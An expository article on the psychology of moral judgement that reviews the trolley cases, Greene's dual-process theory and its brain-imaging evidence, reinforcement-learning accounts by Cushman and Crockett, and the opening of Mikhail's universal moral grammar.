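# The Psychology of Moral Judgement: Dual-Process Theory, Universal Moral Grammar and Machine Ethics

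## The trolley cases and how moral judgement is studied

Moral psychology studies how people judge acts to be right or wrong, and how those judgements affect what they do. Philosophers have long worked on the subject, but most current research is experimental. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins (2025) count more than six thousand journal articles since 2010 that study morality descriptively and empirically. Many of the experiments present people with a sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person would save several others. The best-known dilemmas involve a runaway trolley. Most people would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, and John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, have given competing explanations of this difference.

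### Switch, footbridge and loop

In the switch case, a trolley's brakes have failed, and five workmen on the track ahead cannot get off in time. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead.

The footbridge case keeps the trolley and the five workmen but has no side track. The bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to drop a heavy weight in its path. If the bystander pushes the man off the bridge, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five.

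The loop case is the switch case with some extra track. The side track bends round and joins up with the main line, so a trolley sent down it would carry on and hit the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. The one workman on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop it. (The bodies of the five would likewise stop a trolley coming the other way, so the one is safe if the bystander does nothing.)

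The trolley cases derive from one that Foot (1967) introduced in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She thought most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

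The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the example in a 1976 paper and named it the trolley problem. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes the two cases she added: Frank, a passenger who can turn the trolley after its driver has died of shock, and George, who is standing on the footbridge. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander and added the loop case.

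### Why the verdicts are hard to explain

Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays with the same title as Thomson's paper, locates the problem in a comparison between two cases that lead to the same harms but that most people judge differently. In both the switch and footbridge cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if he does not. If only the number of deaths mattered, people would judge both cases the same way.

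Foot's solution distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are normally stricter. The tram driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, which is much harder to justify. Thomson's bystander poses a problem for this account because he is not the driver. If he leaves the switch alone, he kills nobody and merely lets five people die, so Foot's principle seems to forbid him to throw it, but Thomson thought it clear that he may.

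The obvious next answer is Immanuel Kant's principle that one may not use a person merely as a means. Under Thomson's test for this, an agent uses one person to save five others only if the agent could not have saved the five had the one vanished just beforehand. She applied the test to the trolley cases and to two medical cases. In the transplant case, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs. In Foot's hospital case, doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move.

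| Case | How the one dies | Could the agent save the five if the one vanished? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on the side track | Yes | Permissible |
| Loop | The trolley hits him on the side track, and his body stops it | No | Permissible |
| Footbridge | The trolley hits him after the push | No | Forbidden |
| Transplant | The surgeon removes his organs | No | Forbidden |
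| Hospital | The fumes reach his room | Yes | Forbidden |

The test sorts the switch, footbridge and transplant cases correctly but gets the other two wrong. In the loop case, the bystander needs the workman's body as much as the surgeon needs the visitor's in the transplant case, but Thomson could not believe that a few extra yards of track make a major moral difference from the switch case. In the hospital case, making the gas is wrong even though nobody uses the sixth patient.

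A defender of the Kantian answer could hold that it is wrong to turn the trolley in the loop case, and Thomson conceded that some people feel more discomfort about turning it there. The defender could also reject the loop case as a test of the answer. Lillehammer reports an argument by the philosopher Liezl van Zyl that a bystander can divert the trolley in this case without regarding the workman as a means, even though the rescue depends on his death. But then whether the bystander uses the workman depends on the bystander's attitude, whereas the Kantian answer was attractive because it relied on a plain fact about the situation.

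In 1985, Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and because his method does not in itself infringe that one person's rights. Turning a trolley onto a side track would wrong nobody if the trolley somehow missed the person there, whereas shoving a man off a bridge would wrong him even if he landed unhurt. The proposal fits the verdicts well, but Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain this particular exemption.

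### Which verdicts are right, and what produces them

Utilitarianism, in the version Malle and Robbins call act utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. In deontological ethics, whether an act is permissible depends on whether it conforms to certain rules, such as Kant's rule about treating people as ends. A strict utilitarian sees no basic moral difference between the switch and footbridge cases, while a deontologist can see one but then has to state the rule that separates them. The past fifty years of argument suggest that such a rule is hard to state.

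Psychologists have borrowed the words "utilitarian" and "deontological" to label people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, whatever the reasoning behind them. A utilitarian answer approves the harm that saves more people, and a deontological answer rejects it. The labels can mislead, because a person can give a utilitarian answer without being a utilitarian. In 1985, for example, Thomson approved of turning the trolley and defended her verdict with a theory on which rights normally override appeals to the greater good.

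Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes two senses of the word "morality". In the normative sense, it refers to what is actually good or bad, and in the descriptive sense, to what people judge to be good or bad. The trolley problem raises both kinds of question. Most of the philosophical literature addresses the normative question of which verdicts are right. The descriptive question is how people's minds produce the verdicts they reach, and one could answer it in full without knowing whether anyone should push the man.

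Thomson's later change of mind illustrates how independent the two questions can be. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) recounts that in 2008 she despaired of justifying the two verdicts together and decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, her argument adds a third option, in which the bystander can send the trolley towards himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, though doing so would be admirable. But if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice the workman instead. And if turning the trolley onto the workman is wrong when the third option exists, it seems wrong when the option is missing too. This last step can be doubted, because a bystander who cannot sacrifice himself is not shifting onto the workman a harm he could have borne himself. If Thomson was right, turning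 and pushing would both be wrong and philosophers would have nothing left to reconcile, but psychologists would have just as much to explain, because most people would still approve of turning the trolley.

The descriptive answer may still matter to the normative question. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) point out in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that a judgement formed by an unreliable process, such as racial prejudice, is widely thought to lack justification. It is disputed whether the footbridge verdict is formed by an unreliable process.

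### From stated reasons to fast intuitions

For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists studied moral judgement by studying moral reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, who built on Jean Piaget's work with children, was the central figure. In their review *How (and Where) Does Moral Judgment Work?*, Greene and Haidt (2002) describe his theory as a sequence of six stages. Barrett describes its three broad levels. At the preconventional level, people judge an act by whether it brings punishment or reward. At the conventional level they go by rules that others have laid down, and at the postconventional level they reason about right and wrong for themselves. Kohlberg thought that people advance through practice in looking at a problem from several points of view, which improves their reasoning, and that their reasoning drives their judgements. If reasoning does drive judgement, the reasons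 people state are good evidence of how they reached their verdicts.

By the 1980s many researchers thought that Kohlberg had neglected emotion, and in the 1990s psychologists grew interested in how much the mind does automatically and without awareness. Jonathan Haidt combined both themes in his social intuitionist model of 2001. In this model, moral judgement is much like aesthetic judgement. A person hears of an act and immediately feels approval or disapproval, without being aware of weighing anything. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, as a one-sided search for support for that judgement. Its function is mostly social, since people use it to influence each other and to reach agreement with friends and allies.

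Some of the evidence for the model comes from moral dumbfounding, in which people hold a strong moral judgement but cannot explain or defend it. For example, someone might condemn eating a certain food, concede that it harmed nobody, run out of other reasons, and still condemn it. Such cases are difficult for Kohlberg's theory to explain, because a judgement that people keep after giving up every reason they stated probably did not rest on those reasons.

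Dumbfounding is weaker evidence for the claim that *emotion* produces the judgement. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say which rule it breaks, and nobody takes this as evidence that emotion produces their judgement. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that Haidt and the moral grammar theorists agree that moral judgement is almost entirely automatic but disagree sharply over whether emotion drives it. Confidence in the emotional account has also fallen since its peak. Malle and Robbins describe a decade of work in which several researchers questioned the earlier evidence, found a larger role for reasoning, and reported signs that moral thought can come before the emotion.

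### What a brain scan can show

If people cannot reliably report how they reach a verdict, researchers need other evidence. They have timed people's answers, studied patients with brain damage, and used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

A person reading a dilemma in a scanner is also seeing letters, remembering instructions and getting ready to press a button, and the signal reflects all of this. Researchers therefore compare two tasks that ideally differ only in the process of interest, and look for places in the brain where the signal is stronger during one of them. This difference is called a contrast. When a paper reports that a region "was active", it usually means more active than during the comparison task, so the finding depends heavily on which comparison task the researchers chose.

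Greene and Haidt describe two studies by Jorge Moll and colleagues. In the first, people judged claims with moral content ("They hung an innocent") and claims without it ("Stones are made of water"). The moral claims produced more activity in many areas, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. But the claim about the hanging is also upsetting and about people, and the claim about stones is neither. In the second study, the non-moral claims were also unpleasant and social, such as one about a man who licked a dirty toilet. This time the moral claims produced more activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while the non-moral claims produced more in another part of it and in the left amygdala. Greene and Haidt suspect that if experimenters subtracted emotion, imagery, abstract reasoning and everything else that is not specific to morality, almost nothing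 would remain.

Even a well-chosen contrast shows only that activity in a region correlates with a task. The activity might help to produce the judgement, follow from a judgement already made, or belong to something else that people do while they think about the case. Brain damage gives better evidence of causation, because if people's judgements change after they lose a region, this suggests that the region contributed to those judgements.

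Four brain regions come up repeatedly in this research. According to Greene and Haidt, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, represents how rewarding or punishing things are. Patients with damage in and around it can do well on intelligence tests and still make disastrous decisions in daily life. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, quickly assesses reward and punishment, especially when a person sees something bad. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, supports working memory and other controlled thinking. Psychologists commonly link the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, with detecting conflict between responses, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green.

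Reverse inference is the step from activity in a brain region to the mental process that people associate with it, such as concluding that a person was having an emotional reaction because the amygdala was active. The strength of this inference depends partly on how often the region is active without that process. Suppose a neighbour's kitchen light is on 90% of the time when she is cooking, and before looking you think it 50% likely that she is cooking now. If the light is also on 60% of the time when she is not cooking, seeing it on should raise your estimate only to 60%. If it is on just 10% of the time when she is not cooking, your estimate should rise to 90%.

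Brain regions tend to be involved in more than one mental process. Every region in Greene and Haidt's review had also appeared in studies of non-moral tasks, and the amygdala responds to sad faces and emotional films as well as to pictures of moral wrongs. One mental process may also rely on different regions in different people. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite evidence that emotional processing which normally depends on one set of areas may depend on the lateral frontal cortex in psychopaths. Inferring a mental process from brain activity, known as reverse inference, can still be useful, but its strength depends on how selective the region is. A scan is more persuasive when response times or patient studies support the same conclusion. These limits matter especially for Greene's theory because its early support included a 2001 fMRI experiment.

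### The two rival explanations

According to Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic emotional response that favours the deontological answer, while the thought of throwing a switch mostly does not. Controlled reasoning favours the utilitarian answer, which people therefore readily give in the switch case. In the footbridge case, the emotional response outweighs this reasoning for most people.

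According to Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar, all humans share an innate, unconscious system of rules that analyses an act into causes, intentions, means and side effects before classing it as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The rules forbid pushing the man because harming him is the means of saving the five. They permit flipping the switch because the workman's death on the side track is a side effect. On this theory, people do not need emotion to reach either judgement.

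## Greene's dual-process theory and its brain-imaging evidence

Many theories in psychology divide thinking into automatic and controlled processes, and Greene applied this division to the trolley problem. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, began by observing that no readily accessible set of principles fits people's answers to the switch, footbridge and loop cases. They proposed that the answers differ because the push provokes a stronger emotional response. (In a footnote they compared people's unexplained answers to their knowledge of grammar, a comparison that is central to Mikhail's rival theory.)

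If they were right, brain areas associated with emotion should be more active when people consider dilemmas like the footbridge case than when they consider dilemmas like the switch case. The researchers also predicted that people would be slow to approve of pushing the man, because they would have to overcome an automatic response, as they do when naming the ink colour of a mismatched colour word. Approving of hitting the switch should involve no such delay.

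### The 2001 experiments

The researchers used 60 short dilemmas. They separated the moral dilemmas from the non-moral ones on the basis of pilot participants' responses, and two coders then independently sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal". A dilemma counted as personal if the proposed action met all three of these criteria:

- It could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm.
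- The harm would befall a particular person or members of a particular group.
- The harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else.

All other moral dilemmas counted as impersonal. The criterion about deflected threats echoes Thomson's 1985 proposal about the trolley. Greene and colleagues thought a person who deflects a threat has merely "edited" a harm that someone or something else "authored", and they expected this to be less upsetting to think about.

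| Condition | Typical dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Personal | Pushing the man off the footbridge; stealing one person's organs to save five; throwing people off a sinking lifeboat |
| Impersonal | Diverting the trolley with a switch; keeping the money from a lost wallet; voting for a policy expected to cause more deaths than its alternatives |
| Non-moral | Choosing between a bus and a train when time is short; choosing which of two coupons to use |

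Nine undergraduates took part in each of two experiments. Each participant lay in an fMRI scanner and read each dilemma at their own pace over three screens, with a limit of 46 seconds per dilemma. The last screen asked whether a certain action was appropriate, and the participant answered by pressing one of two buttons. The researchers measured brain activity over about sixteen seconds around the button press, which allowed for the few seconds' delay before blood oxygen responds to neural activity.

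In both experiments, the medial frontal gyrus, posterior cingulate gyrus and angular gyrus were more active during personal dilemmas than during the other two kinds. Earlier studies had associated all three areas with emotion. Parietal areas associated with working memory were less active during personal dilemmas. Part of the right dlPFC was also less active in the first experiment, but not in the second.

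Impersonal moral dilemmas mostly produced the same brain activity as non-moral ones, although activity in the posterior cingulate differed between them in both experiments. In these areas, a decision about a lost wallet apparently resembled a decision about coupons more than one about pushing a man off a bridge. This is some evidence against the idea that all moral judgements share one distinctive process.

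In the second experiment, participants took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" to personal dilemmas. For the other two kinds of dilemma, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

People might be slow to approve of the push only because that answer is unusual. To separate the two explanations, the researchers included personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In the crying-baby case, a parent and baby are hiding with other people from enemy soldiers, who will find and kill them all if they hear the baby cry. The parent can prevent this only by smothering the baby. Most participants judged this appropriate, but their approvals were still slower than rejections of acts like pushing the man, which were also majority answers.

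### How much the 2001 results support

Greene and colleagues had good reason to rely heavily on the response times. Brain activity during a judgement could be a by-product of it, but a response that slows down people who answer against it must be affecting how they answer. However, Greene later accepted a reanalysis that undermined the response-time evidence.

The remaining evidence is the brain activity, and inferring emotion from it is a reverse inference. Neuroscientists now assign most of the areas that were more active during personal dilemmas to the default mode network, which supports remembering the past, imagining the future and picturing hypothetical events. Participants may have pictured the footbridge dilemma more vividly than the switch dilemma. Vivid pictures may well cause stronger emotions, but the scans do not show that they did here.

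In a follow-up with five participants, naming the colours of emotional words did not significantly activate the areas that Greene and colleagues had linked with emotion, but personal dilemmas again activated the medial frontal gyrus. The researchers concluded that mere exposure to emotional words could not explain the activity in that area. This control is useful but slightly awkward for the theory, because it is harder to call an area emotional if it does not respond to emotional words. The researchers suggested that the medial frontal gyrus helps to integrate emotion with other thinking in complex decisions. They could not get usable images of the orbitofrontal cortex, another area that some neuroscientists considered important for moral judgement.

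Another problem is that the personal and impersonal dilemmas differ in much more than how "up close and personal" they are. For example, stealing organs is a violent crime, while keeping money from a wallet injures nobody. A contrast between the two sets picks up every such difference. Mikhail later exploited these loose categories by reclassifying the dilemmas.

Greene and colleagues were fairly modest about their findings. They called the personal-impersonal distinction a useful "first cut" and expected better accounts of what provokes the emotional response. They denied that emotion was the only influence on people's answers, since some participants had apparently answered in spite of their emotions. They described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because they had not tried to show that any judgement was right or wrong. They left open whether knowing how people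 form moral judgements should change people's attitudes to them, though Greene later used such findings to argue against deontology.

### The crying baby and the 2004 study

The 2001 experiments mainly concerned the emotional side of the theory and provided little direct evidence that controlled reasoning favours utilitarian answers. Greene and colleagues (2004) looked for such evidence in a larger study of 41 people, reported in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*.

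Greene and his colleagues compared difficult personal dilemmas with easy ones, classifying them by response time. The crying-baby case is a difficult dilemma. Smothering a baby is horrible, but refusing saves nobody, because soldiers will kill the baby anyway. People answer slowly and disagree. In an easy personal dilemma, the act is also horrible but has no comparable benefit. For example, when a teenage mother considers killing her unwanted newborn, most people quickly reject the act.

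The dual-process theory predicts that difficult dilemmas produce a conflict between emotional response and reasoning, and that people need cognitive control to resolve it. The scans fitted this prediction, as the anterior cingulate cortex and the dlPFC, the regions associated with conflict and control, were both more active during difficult dilemmas than during easy ones.

The researchers then compared utilitarian and deontological answers to the difficult dilemmas. Several frontal and parietal regions, including parts of the dlPFC, were more active when participants gave utilitarian answers. This contrast is more informative than the 2001 contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas because it compares different answers to the same kinds of dilemma, so differences in brain activity are less likely to come from the stories' wording or amount of violence.

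The link between dlPFC activity and utilitarian judgements is only a correlation. The dlPFC contributes to many kinds of effortful thought, so its activity does not show whether participants were weighing lives, suppressing an emotion or looking for a reason to approve of something that repelled them. According to the dual-process theory, reasoning pushes people towards the utilitarian answer, but scans cannot easily distinguish this from reasoning that people do after they have begun to lean that way.

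The posterior cingulate fitted the theory poorly. The 2001 paper had counted it among the areas associated with emotion, but it was also more active for utilitarian answers. If its activity was a sign of emotion in 2001, it should be one here too, and utilitarian answers would then involve more emotion than a simple contrast between feeling and reasoning allows. If its activity means something else, the 2001 result loses part of its support. The theory can survive the first possibility, because it does not require utilitarian reasoning to be free of emotion. Greene and his colleagues eventually moved away from a simple opposition between emotion and cognition.

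Greene and colleagues ended their 2004 paper by suggesting that the long philosophical controversy over utilitarianism might reflect a tension between competing systems in the brain, a bolder speculation than any in their 2001 paper.

### What provokes the emotional response

The dual-process theory does not by itself specify which features of an act provoke the automatic response. Greene (2009) stressed this point in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, his reply to critics who had reanalysed the 2001 response times. The personal-impersonal distinction was one hypothesis about those features, and he argued that the theory could be true even if that hypothesis was wrong.

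This defence is fair, but if Greene can call any feature an emotional trigger once experiments show that it affects people's answers, his theory risks fitting any result. He therefore needed to specify what the trigger was and test that account on cases other than those it was based on.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, proposed that one trigger is *personal force*. An agent applies personal force to a victim when the agent's muscles generate the force that directly hits the victim. Pushing someone with a pole counts, because the pole only transmits the push. Shooting someone does not count, because an explosion propels the bullet. Pulling a lever that drops a weight on someone does not count either.

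The researchers gave each participant one of four versions of the footbridge case. In each version, a bystander called Joe can stop the trolley by putting a workman with a heavy backpack in front of it.

| How Joe gets the workman onto the track | Participants | Close to the victim? | Touches the victim? | Personal force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
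| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Participants rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. Neither closeness nor touch made a significant difference, but participants judged pushing with the pole less acceptable than opening the trapdoor with the nearby switch, a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers had also asked how likely Joe's plan was to work in real life, since people might object to the push only because they doubt that a man can stop a trolley. People who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

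A separate experiment tested the same question with a speedboat that can rescue five drowning swimmers only if it loses a passenger. The 91 participants rated the act from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"). The average rating was 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 when he used an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back.

In all these cases the agent harms someone as a means of saving others. To find out whether personal force also matters when the harm is a side effect, the researchers varied the two features independently. They used Thomson's loop case and a version of it in which a heavy weight behind the workman stops the trolley, so that his death is only a side effect. In two other cases, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, but another man is in his way. Joe either deliberately pushes the man off to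 get past or knocks him off by running into him.

Participants judged the deliberate push less acceptable than each of the other three acts, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The collision involved physical contact, direct harm and muscular force, yet participants judged it about as acceptable as diverting a trolley.

The researchers then reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study and found a similar pattern, again on the scale from 1 to 7:

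| | With personal force | Without personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Harm is a side effect | 4.53 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the ratings only when the harm was a means. In this experiment, the distinction between means and side effects mattered even without personal force, though less than with it. In the loop experiment, the distinction had made no difference without personal force, and Greene and colleagues calculated that they had a 97% chance of detecting even a small effect. Mikhail had earlier found a difference between the two loop cases, which they attributed to the wording, because only one version had described the victim himself as a "heavy object".

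The two sets of results have different implications for Mikhail's theory. If people distinguish means from side effects only when personal force is involved, a rule about intentions cannot fully explain their verdicts. Such a rule could partly explain them if people also draw the distinction without personal force. Greene and colleagues suggested that the mind monitors plans of action and rejects those that aim at harming someone through direct bodily force. Their proposal, like Mikhail's, implies that people unconsciously analyse the structure of an act before they react to it. It differs mainly in giving a role to muscular force, which a rule resembling a legal principle would have little reason to include.

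### From emotion and reason to automatic and manual modes

Greene often explains the theory by comparing the mind to a camera. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), a conference talk, he compared intuitive emotional responses to automatic settings such as "portrait" and "landscape", and conscious reasoning to manual mode. Automatic settings are efficient but inflexible, while manual mode takes more effort but can handle situations the manufacturer did not foresee. Greene holds that good moral judgement needs both, just as a photographer does.

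The camera analogy shifts the emphasis from emotion to flexibility. An automatic moral response can be useful in the circumstances that shaped it but misleading in an unusual case such as the footbridge. The analogy does not settle whether the footbridge verdict is a mistake, because a photographer can judge a setting by looking at the picture, while people who disagree about the footbridge disagree about what a good result would be.

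Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) described the two systems more literally in *Our multi-system moral psychology*. They held that the controlled system consciously applies explicit principles, and that the automatic system produces feelings by processes that people cannot inspect. They still called the systems "cognitive" and "affective". Fiery Cushman, a psychologist who had worked with Greene on personal force, soon argued that these labels were inadequate.

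Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, pointed out that calculating that five is more than one does not motivate anyone to act. The process behind utilitarian answers must also treat saving five as *better*, so it must involve some feeling or motivation. And people must process enough information to tell a push from a switch before they can react more strongly to the push. Both processes therefore need cognition and emotion. On this view, the posterior cingulate result from 2004 is not very surprising.

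Cushman proposed that one process attaches value directly to actions, such as hitting, while the other attaches value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and works out which action leads to the best outcome.

For some of his evidence, he and his colleagues had people perform pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or smashing a plastic doll against a table. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. The response was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. In other studies, people rated how upset they would feel about harmless actions that seem violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about injuries they only witness, such as a footballer breaking his leg. Discomfort with the violent-seeming actions strongly predicted deontological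 answers to sacrificial dilemmas, even when people took the two tests two years apart. Discomfort with the injuries predicted those answers weakly or not at all.

### Cached values and forward models

Cushman took his distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments. A *model-based* learner builds a forward model, an internal map of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to look ahead. This is flexible but laborious. A *model-free* learner, which has no such map, stores, or caches, a value for each action in each situation, based on how well that action turned out before. This is quick, but the cached value can be out of date.

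Experiments on rats illustrate the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it loses interest in food and puts it back by the lever. A rat that used a forward model would have no reason to press. Under some conditions, rats press anyway, apparently because pressing has acquired a value of its own. (Under other conditions they stop, so rats seem to have both kinds of learning.)

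A model-free learner updates its cached value by a fraction of the difference between what it got and what it expected:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a cached value of 0 for pushing people. Each push ends with a crying playmate and an angry adult, an outcome worth −8, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first push lowers the cached value to −4, the second to −6 and the third to −7. Cushman cites evidence that people can also acquire such values by watching others or by being told what happens, which would explain why students who have never shot anyone dislike firing a fake gun.

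The neuroscientist Molly Crockett independently developed a similar account. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes the systems as experts that "vote" for actions. In this model, the brain adds up the values the systems give each action and converts the totals into probabilities of choosing each one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forward model of the adult on the footbridge counts each death as −1. Pushing leads to one death and doing nothing leads to five, so the model gives −1 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing. The cached value of pushing people adds another −7, bringing the total for pushing to −8, so doing nothing scores higher. Hitting a switch has no history of upsetting anybody, so its cached value is 0 and its total is −1, which is higher than the −5 for doing nothing.

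To convert the totals into probabilities, let *d* be the total for acting minus the total for doing nothing, and let the probability of approving be 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5*d*)). The 0.5 sets how sensitive the probability is to *d*.

| Case | Forward model | Cached value | Total for acting | Total for doing nothing | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | −1 | −7 | −8 | −5 | 18% |
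| Switch | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 88% |

The forward model gives acting the same advantage in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the cached value. That value was learned on the playground, where pushing people made things worse, and it does not change when pushing would save five lives. The forward model's output does change with the number of lives saved. If the push would save eight people, the totals would be equal and the probability of approval would be 50%.

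These sums explain why people dislike pushing, but not why they distinguish between means and side effects. Cushman proposes that choosing a subgoal is itself a kind of action and can acquire a cached value. Pushing the man requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly when pursued. The bystander at the switch needs only the subgoal "divert a train", which has no similar history of bad outcomes.

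Crockett's solution uses another system, the Pavlovian system, which reflexively withdraws from anything aversive. It can interrupt looking ahead, so that a person stops following a branch of possibilities on reaching something terrible. Suppose that saving the five is worth +5 and killing the one is worth −1. In the switch case, the two outcomes are on separate branches. If a person stops at the death and ignores it, saving the five still counts, so hitting the switch is worth +5. In a footbridge case with a trapdoor, the five survive only because the man's body stops the trolley. A person who stops at the man's death never gets as far as the five being saved, so the act is worth 0.

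Both solutions assume that the mind has already worked out which harms are means and which are side effects. Crockett acknowledged this and borrowed this step from Mikhail's theory, proposing that the forward model turns a story into a structural description of actions and outcomes. Her account therefore partly merges the two theories. In it, the mind represents the act through something like Mikhail's analysis, but judges it using learned or reflexive values rather than his deontic rules.

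The learning account also has less direct evidence than its fit with the trolley cases might suggest. Ayars (2016) objected that people learn to dislike many actions without thinking them morally wrong, so moral condemnation must need something more than a bad cached value. She also noted that there is little evidence for a central prediction of the account, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements. Cushman offered a more specific prediction for future research, that shoving a man off a bridge with one's buttocks should seem less wrong than pushing him by hand, because it involves as much contact and force but is a much less typical way of hurting people.

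### What the theory predicts

The dual-process theory makes predictions that do not depend on brain scans, and the numbers in the footbridge example help illustrate them.

If damage to the vmPFC weakens the automatic response but leaves reasoning intact, patients should give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case but answer the switch case much as other people do. Several studies of patients have reported this general pattern. In the example, reducing the weight of the cached value to a quarter would raise the probability of approving the push from 18% to 75% and leave the probability for the switch at 88%. An equally large change in both cases would suggest that the damage had affected something else, such as how much patients care about killing in general.

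Mental load, created by giving people a second demanding task while they consider a dilemma, should interfere with controlled reasoning but not with the automatic response. Utilitarian answers to the footbridge case should become rarer or slower, and a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues found them slower. If load halved the influence of the forward model in the example, approval of the push would fall from 18% to 8%. But approval of the switch would also fall, from 88% to 73%, because the forward model provides the only reason to hit it. To predict an effect on personal dilemmas alone, the theory needs the further assumption that comparing one death with five is easy enough to do under load when no strong response opposes it.

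As in 2001, the theory predicts that people take longer to approve of the push than to reject it, but that they show no such delay in approving of the switch. If approval were equally slow in both cases, something other than a conflict with emotion would have to explain the delay.

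## Mikhail's universal moral grammar

Crockett's and Greene's accounts both depend on people's ability to tell means from side effects. Mikhail's theory is mainly about how they do this. He thinks that once the mind has analysed an act in enough detail, a few rules like those in law can produce the verdict.

### Rawls's comparison with grammar

Mikhail started from a short passage in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the political philosopher John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Most English speakers feel that "a big red bus" is right and "a red big bus" is wrong, though few could say why. A linguist tries to state principles that sort sentences as the speaker does, and these are usually much more complicated than any grammar rule the speaker remembers from school. Rawls thought the principles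 behind the sense of justice might go just as far beyond the moral rules people can quote.

As Phelan explains in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review of Mikhail's 2011 book of the same name, Mikhail tries to vindicate this comparison by modelling moral thought on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) also took it up in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, arguing that all humans have a moral faculty, which judges actions by their causes and consequences. The philosopher Ron Mallon replied in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that the comparison could usefully guide research even if it proved weak.

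Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, or knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. The sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died), but most people lose track of it. Linguists attribute this to limited memory rather than to poor knowledge of grammar.

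In the moral case, competence is the system of principles in a person's mind, and performance is the answer the person gives, which may be affected by tiredness, bias or confusion about the question. Rawls made a similar allowance by relying on *considered judgements*, which people make when they are not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer.

The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but a defender of the theory could misuse it by calling every verdict that conflicts with the theory a performance error. Linguists have independent evidence that the trouble people have with the rat sentence is a performance error, because people can usually make sense of it with a pencil and enough time. A defender of moral grammar needs similar evidence before dismissing a verdict.

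In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) drew another distinction to criticise Kohlberg. A person's *operative* principles guide her judgements, and her *express* principles are the ones she states when she tries to justify those judgements. Kohlberg had studied what people said, but Mikhail and his colleagues saw no reason to assume that people know their operative principles, can discover them by introspection or can describe them accurately.

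### Why the mind would need rules

People readily judge acts they have never come across. Someone reading about the loop case for the first time has no remembered verdict on it, and anyone can invent more cases by adding tracks, weights and bystanders. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) concluded from such properties of moral judgement that the mind contains a moral grammar. Chomsky had argued in the same way from the fact that speakers understand sentences they have never heard.

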